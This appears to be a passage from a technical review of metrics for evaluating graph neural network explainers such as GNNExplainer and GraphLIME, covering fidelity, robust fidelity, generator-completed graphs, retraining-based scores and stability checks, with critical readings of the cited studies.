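$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(S)$$

$\text{Fid}_+$ is the drop in the model's output $f$ after removing the explanation, so higher is better. $\text{Fid}_-$ is the drop after keeping only the explanation, so lower is better. Most papers use class probabilities for $f$ and average the scores over many graphs.

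The two-edge model outputs a score of 2 when both edges are present or when only the motif edge is present. It outputs 3 when only the background edge is present, a case that never occurs in the data.

| Explanation | Score after removing it | Fid₊ | Score after keeping only it | Fid₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif edge | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Background edge | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The background edge scores better on both measures, although it is irrelevant to the model. If an explainer chose this edge because of the impossible graph, measuring fidelity would repeat the error and appear to confirm the explanation.

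The motif edge would do better on both scores if fidelity measured the size of the change but not its direction, much as it does under an objective that matches the original score. The two edges tie if fidelity only measures whether the predicted class changes, because every graph in the table is in class 1.

Fidelity may also favour mask learners, since GNNExplainer's loss and $\text{Fid}_-$ both fall as the class probability on the masked graph rises. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Pahwa and colleagues (2023) compared perturbation explainers by sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the explanation alone gives the original class. No method was best on every dataset, but they recommended GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. They attributed GNNExplainer's advantage partly to a loss that directly targets sufficiency. GraphLIME does not optimise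 anything similar, so a comparison by fidelity would disadvantage it.

Fidelity also does not account for the size of an explanation. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a $\text{Fid}_-$ of 0, so fidelity scores are comparable only between explanations of about the same size.

### Removing only some of the edges

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) reduces the distribution shift by making smaller changes to the graph.

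1. For the robust version of $\text{Fid}_+$, remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% and keep all the other edges.
2. For the robust version of $\text{Fid}_-$, keep the whole explanation and remove each of the other edges with a probability of 10%.
3. Repeat this for 50 random samples and average the fall in the output.

Suppose an explanation is a motif with six edges. In 53% of the samples for $\text{Fid}_+$, all six edges remain and the output does not change. Most of the other samples lack only one or two motif edges, so they are much closer to real graphs than a background with no motif. Removing even fewer edges would reduce the shift further, but it would also make the score worse at distinguishing explanations, since every explanation scores 0 when no edges are removed.

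The correction does not help in the two-edge model, because the background edge, which is the wrong one, still gets the better result on both scores. Removing the motif edge 10% of the time changes its $\text{Fid}_+$ from −1 to −0.1, while the background edge still scores 0. The background edge's $\text{Fid}_-$ also changes from −1 to −0.1, while the motif edge's stays at 0.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method by removing some motif edges from correct, labelled explanations and adding some background edges. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the number of edges by which an explanation differed from the correct one. $\text{Fid}_+$ should fall as this number rises, so the ideal correlation is −1. The ordinary score had a positive correlation in four of the eight combinations of dataset and GNN. The robust score had a correlation between −0.99 and −1 in seven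 of the eight.

These correlations show that robust fidelity detects missing motif edges, but not that it penalises irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with a fixed proportion of added background edges, then averaged the results, so the explanations being compared differed mainly in how many motif edges were missing. They acknowledge that redundant edges usually improve fidelity scores and that their correction does not solve this.

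The exception was a GIN on Tree-Grid, where the robust $\text{Fid}_+$ had a correlation of +1 when it should have been −1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalised poorly. The model may also have relied on something other than the labelled grids, in which case the scores could be right despite disagreeing with labels that are wrong for this model.

### Completing the explanation

Wu and colleagues turn the explanation into a more realistic graph before running the GNN.

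1. Train a generator to add plausible edges to subgraphs. Its training rewards it for reconstructing real graphs, for separating the classes, and for producing graphs that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.
2. Generate many completed versions $G^*$ of the explanation $S$.
3. Run the GNN on them and average the probability of the predicted class.

The score is

$$\sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S)\, f(G^*)$$

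Wu and colleagues derive this evaluation from the front-door adjustment, which estimates a causal effect through an intermediate variable, here the completed graph. They call the evaluation "deconfounded" because it aims to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the distribution shift. The full formula also averages over other subgraphs, but this doesn't change the result if the GNN's output depends only on the completed graph.

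In one example, the explanation of a negative film review contained "weak" and a link between "n't" and "funny". The GNN gave the negative class a probability of 0.385 from this explanation alone, but an average of 0.913 over 50 completed versions of it.

Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers by this score and by ordinary removal, and compared both rankings with a reference. The reference was the share of labelled edges in the explanations for the synthetic TR3 graphs and the digit graphs, and the judgement of 70 volunteers for the film reviews.

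| Dataset | Rank correlation, ordinary removal | Rank correlation, completed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The improvement on the first two datasets is large, but the method is much less reliable for checking a single explanation. Among GNNExplainer's explanations of digit graphs, the correlation between the score and the share of labelled edges rose only from −0.11 to 0.17. The explainers' average scores on this dataset also differed little, ranging from 10.8% to 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

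The generator also removes only part of the shift. Completing the correct motifs in TR3 raised the average class probability from 0.438 to 0.603, compared with 0.958 for the original graphs. One reason may be that the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation, so it cannot supply a missing background. Some of the completed reviews were ungrammatical.

### Training a new model on the explanations

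In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which uses explanations to train a new GNN. They assume that the true causes of a label stay the same when other properties of the data change. A GNN that focuses on these causes should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs.

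1. Divide the graphs into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary GNN on one group.
2. Run an explainer and find the connected pattern that occurs most often in its explanations.
3. Mark the nodes that match this pattern as relevant and the others as irrelevant.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at irrelevant nodes, so that it learns to ignore them.
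5. Test both GNNs on the other groups and calculate

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the new GNN} - \text{accuracy of the ordinary GNN}}{\text{accuracy of the ordinary GNN}} \times 100\%$$

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using eight explainers and four GNN architectures.

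Correct explanations, taken from planted motifs or expert annotations, usually improved accuracy. The reported improvements ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% with a GAT, but with a GIN the annotations reduced accuracy in two of the four weight groups of the Fluoride-Carbonyl dataset. Zhang and colleagues also report only the highest of the three results for each group, which biases the scores upwards. If the explanations had no effect and each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest of three independent results would still be positive 87.5% of the time.

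On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the expert annotations. On a synthetic dataset with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because of step 2. The most common pattern was often just three nodes in a row, which matched every node in the graph. This left no nodes to mark as irrelevant, so the new GNN was trained in the same way as the ordinary one. We can therefore infer little about an explainer from a score of zero in this case.

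EGS measures how useful an explanation is for the task more than how faithful it is to a given GNN. Suppose a GNN identifies mutagenic molecules by a carbon ring that often accompanies the chemical group that makes them mutagenic. An explainer that credits the ring describes this GNN correctly, but a new GNN trained to focus on the ring would generalise poorly. An explainer that wrongly credits the chemical group would get a higher score.

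Retraining can also give misleading results when the data contain redundant information. Kosan and colleagues removed explanations from graphs and trained new GNNs on what remained. These GNNs often performed about as well as the original. The original GNN may still have relied on the removed edges, since a new GNN can learn to use other edges that carry the same information.

### An early comparison of mask learners and surrogates

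Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explainers and two random baselines on nine datasets. Their 2021 study predates most of the corrections for distribution shift, but it is one of the few to test GraphLIME alongside several perturbation methods. Every explanation kept the top 25% of features or edges.

They define the unfaithfulness of an explanation $E$ as

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|} \sum_{G' \in \mathcal K} \big\| f(G') - f(t(E, G')) \big\|_2$$

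Here $f$ gives the full list of class probabilities. The set $\mathcal K$ contains the target's neighbourhood and slightly altered copies of it, with noise in some features or a few rewired edges. The function $t$ applies the explanation as a mask. The score is the average change in the GNN's output after masking, and lower is better. Like fidelity, the score depends on masked inputs, so it can also reflect distribution shift.

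They define instability as the distance between the explanations of a node and of a slightly altered copy.

The table shows unfaithfulness on four datasets. Recidivism and Credit contain people linked by similar records, and Computer science is a large citation network.

| Method | Recidivism | Credit | Cora | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.431 |
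| GNNExplainer | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.586 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.128 | 0.283 | 0.016 | 0.413 |
| Random features | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| GraphLIME | 0.191 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.260 |

On average across the node-classification datasets, the perturbation methods did 23.8% better than the others on unfaithfulness, while the surrogates did 55.1% better on instability. But results varied widely within each family and between datasets. GraphLIME had the lowest unfaithfulness on five of the nine datasets, GraphMask on two and random edges on two. The tables in Agarwal and colleagues' paper do not support their statement that random edges did best on most datasets.

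The random baselines are more informative when each explainer is compared with one that masks the same kind of input. On Recidivism, masking random features changed the output almost eight times as much as masking random edges. GraphLIME did better than random features on all eight node-classification datasets, but it looks poor beside random edges because of this difference. GNNExplainer's scores were within 0.003 of those for random edges on all eight datasets.

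GNNExplainer's instability was also close to chance. Two independent random selections of 25% of the inputs would differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, giving an instability of 0.375. GNNExplainer scored between 0.374 and 0.377 on six of the eight datasets, so its explanations of a node and a slightly altered copy differed about as much as two random selections would. Random starting masks and unfinished optimisation could both contribute to this.

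The differences on Cora are too small to mean much. A typical paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words. An explanation with 25% of the features has 358 words, so it can include every word in the paper. The masks also change only the target node's features, so the GNN still receives the neighbours' words.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive upper bounds on these scores. For GraphLIME, unfaithfulness is at most

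$$\gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal K|}{|\mathcal K|}\,\big\|(1-r)\circ x\big\|_2$$

where $x$ contains the target's features, $r$ is 1 for each feature in the explanation and 0 for the others, and $\gamma$ depends on the GNN's weights. If the features are words coded as 0 or 1, the last factor is the square root of the number of words in the paper that the explanation leaves out. The bound depends on how many words are missing, not on which ones. It is the same whether the explanation omits four decisive words or four irrelevant ones.

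A second bound limits how much GraphLIME's coefficients change when noise alters the similarities between nodes. Its proof leaves out the lasso penalty and requires the similarity matrix for each feature to have an inverse. If two nodes have the same value for a feature, their rows in this matrix are identical, so no inverse exists. This happens in every neighbourhood of three or more nodes when features are 0 or 1, as they are in Cora, so the proof does not cover GraphLIME on that dataset.

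### Stability across runs and models

Kosan and colleagues tested stability in more detail, but only for perturbation methods. They measured the Jaccard similarity of two explanations, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For two explanations of ten edges each, a similarity of 0.47 means they share about six.

Adding a few random edges to the graphs changed the explanations that every method produced. Explainers that train one network to explain many predictions, such as PGExplainer and RCExplainer, were more stable than GNNExplainer. Explanations were less stable on IMDB-B, a dataset of dense graphs that give an explainer many edges to choose from.

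Kosan and colleagues also varied the explainer's random seed and, separately, the architecture of the GNN. The table shows average similarities calculated from their results. The architecture columns compare explanations of a GCN with those of a GAT, a GIN and GraphSAGE.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
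| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Two GNNs can reach the same prediction by relying on different inputs, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Low similarity between explanations across architectures is therefore not necessarily a stability problem, though Kosan and colleagues treat it as one. RCExplainer's explanations changed much more with the architecture than with the seed, which is consistent with this. For GNNExplainer, changing the seed altered the explanations almost as much as changing the GNN, so a user who saw different explanations for two models could not tell from one run of each whether the models worked differently.

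GNNExplainer's sufficiency varied little between random seeds, even though the edges it selected changed. Many different explanations can therefore have similar fidelity, so a good score does not show that an explanation's edges are the ones the GNN uses.

### Checks for a single explanation

One check is to compare the explanation's fidelity with that of at least 100 random explanations of the same size and kind. If the explainer returns connected subgraphs around a node, the random ones should also be connected and contain that node. If 20 of 100 random explanations score at least as well, the explainer's score is weak evidence in its favour. Beating the random explanations does not rule out distribution shift, because the background edge would also do well in this comparison.

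**Running the explainer with several seeds shows which edges it lists consistently.** Suppose a graph has 30 edges and each explanation lists ten. If the explainer picked edges at random, a given edge would have a one in three chance of appearing in a single run and a 0.4% chance of appearing in all five runs. Edges that recur this often are unlikely to be there by chance, though a systematic error can recur too. GraphLIME has no random starting mask, so rerunning it on random subsets of the neighbouring nodes is a better test.

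One check is to make a small change to the graph that preserves the prediction, and see whether the explanation stays about the same. The change can be adding or removing an edge outside the explanation, or altering a feature outside it, as long as the graph remains realistic. Before explaining the new graph, it is necessary to run the GNN on it and confirm that the class probabilities hardly change. A difference between the explanations is informative only if it is larger than the difference between seeds on the original graph. The change may also make the GNN reach the same prediction in a different way, so one altered graph is not enough.

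One check is to compare the features credited by a mask learner, such as GNNExplainer, with those credited by GraphLIME. GNNExplainer's feature mask depends on altered inputs, whereas GraphLIME uses only real nodes, so they tend to make different errors. If both credit the same word, distribution shift is less likely to be the reason.

Some overlap will occur by chance. Two random lists of ten words from Cora's 1,433 would share 0.07 words on average. But if the neighbourhood contains five papers with 18 words each, it has at most 90 different words. Two random lists of ten drawn from those words would share at least one on average, so a single shared word means little.

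When the two methods disagree, the reason may be a known limitation of one of them. GraphLIME, for example, cannot credit a word that every paper in the neighbourhood contains. To help decide between the two explanations, one can replace the disputed word's value with one from a similar paper and run the GNN again.
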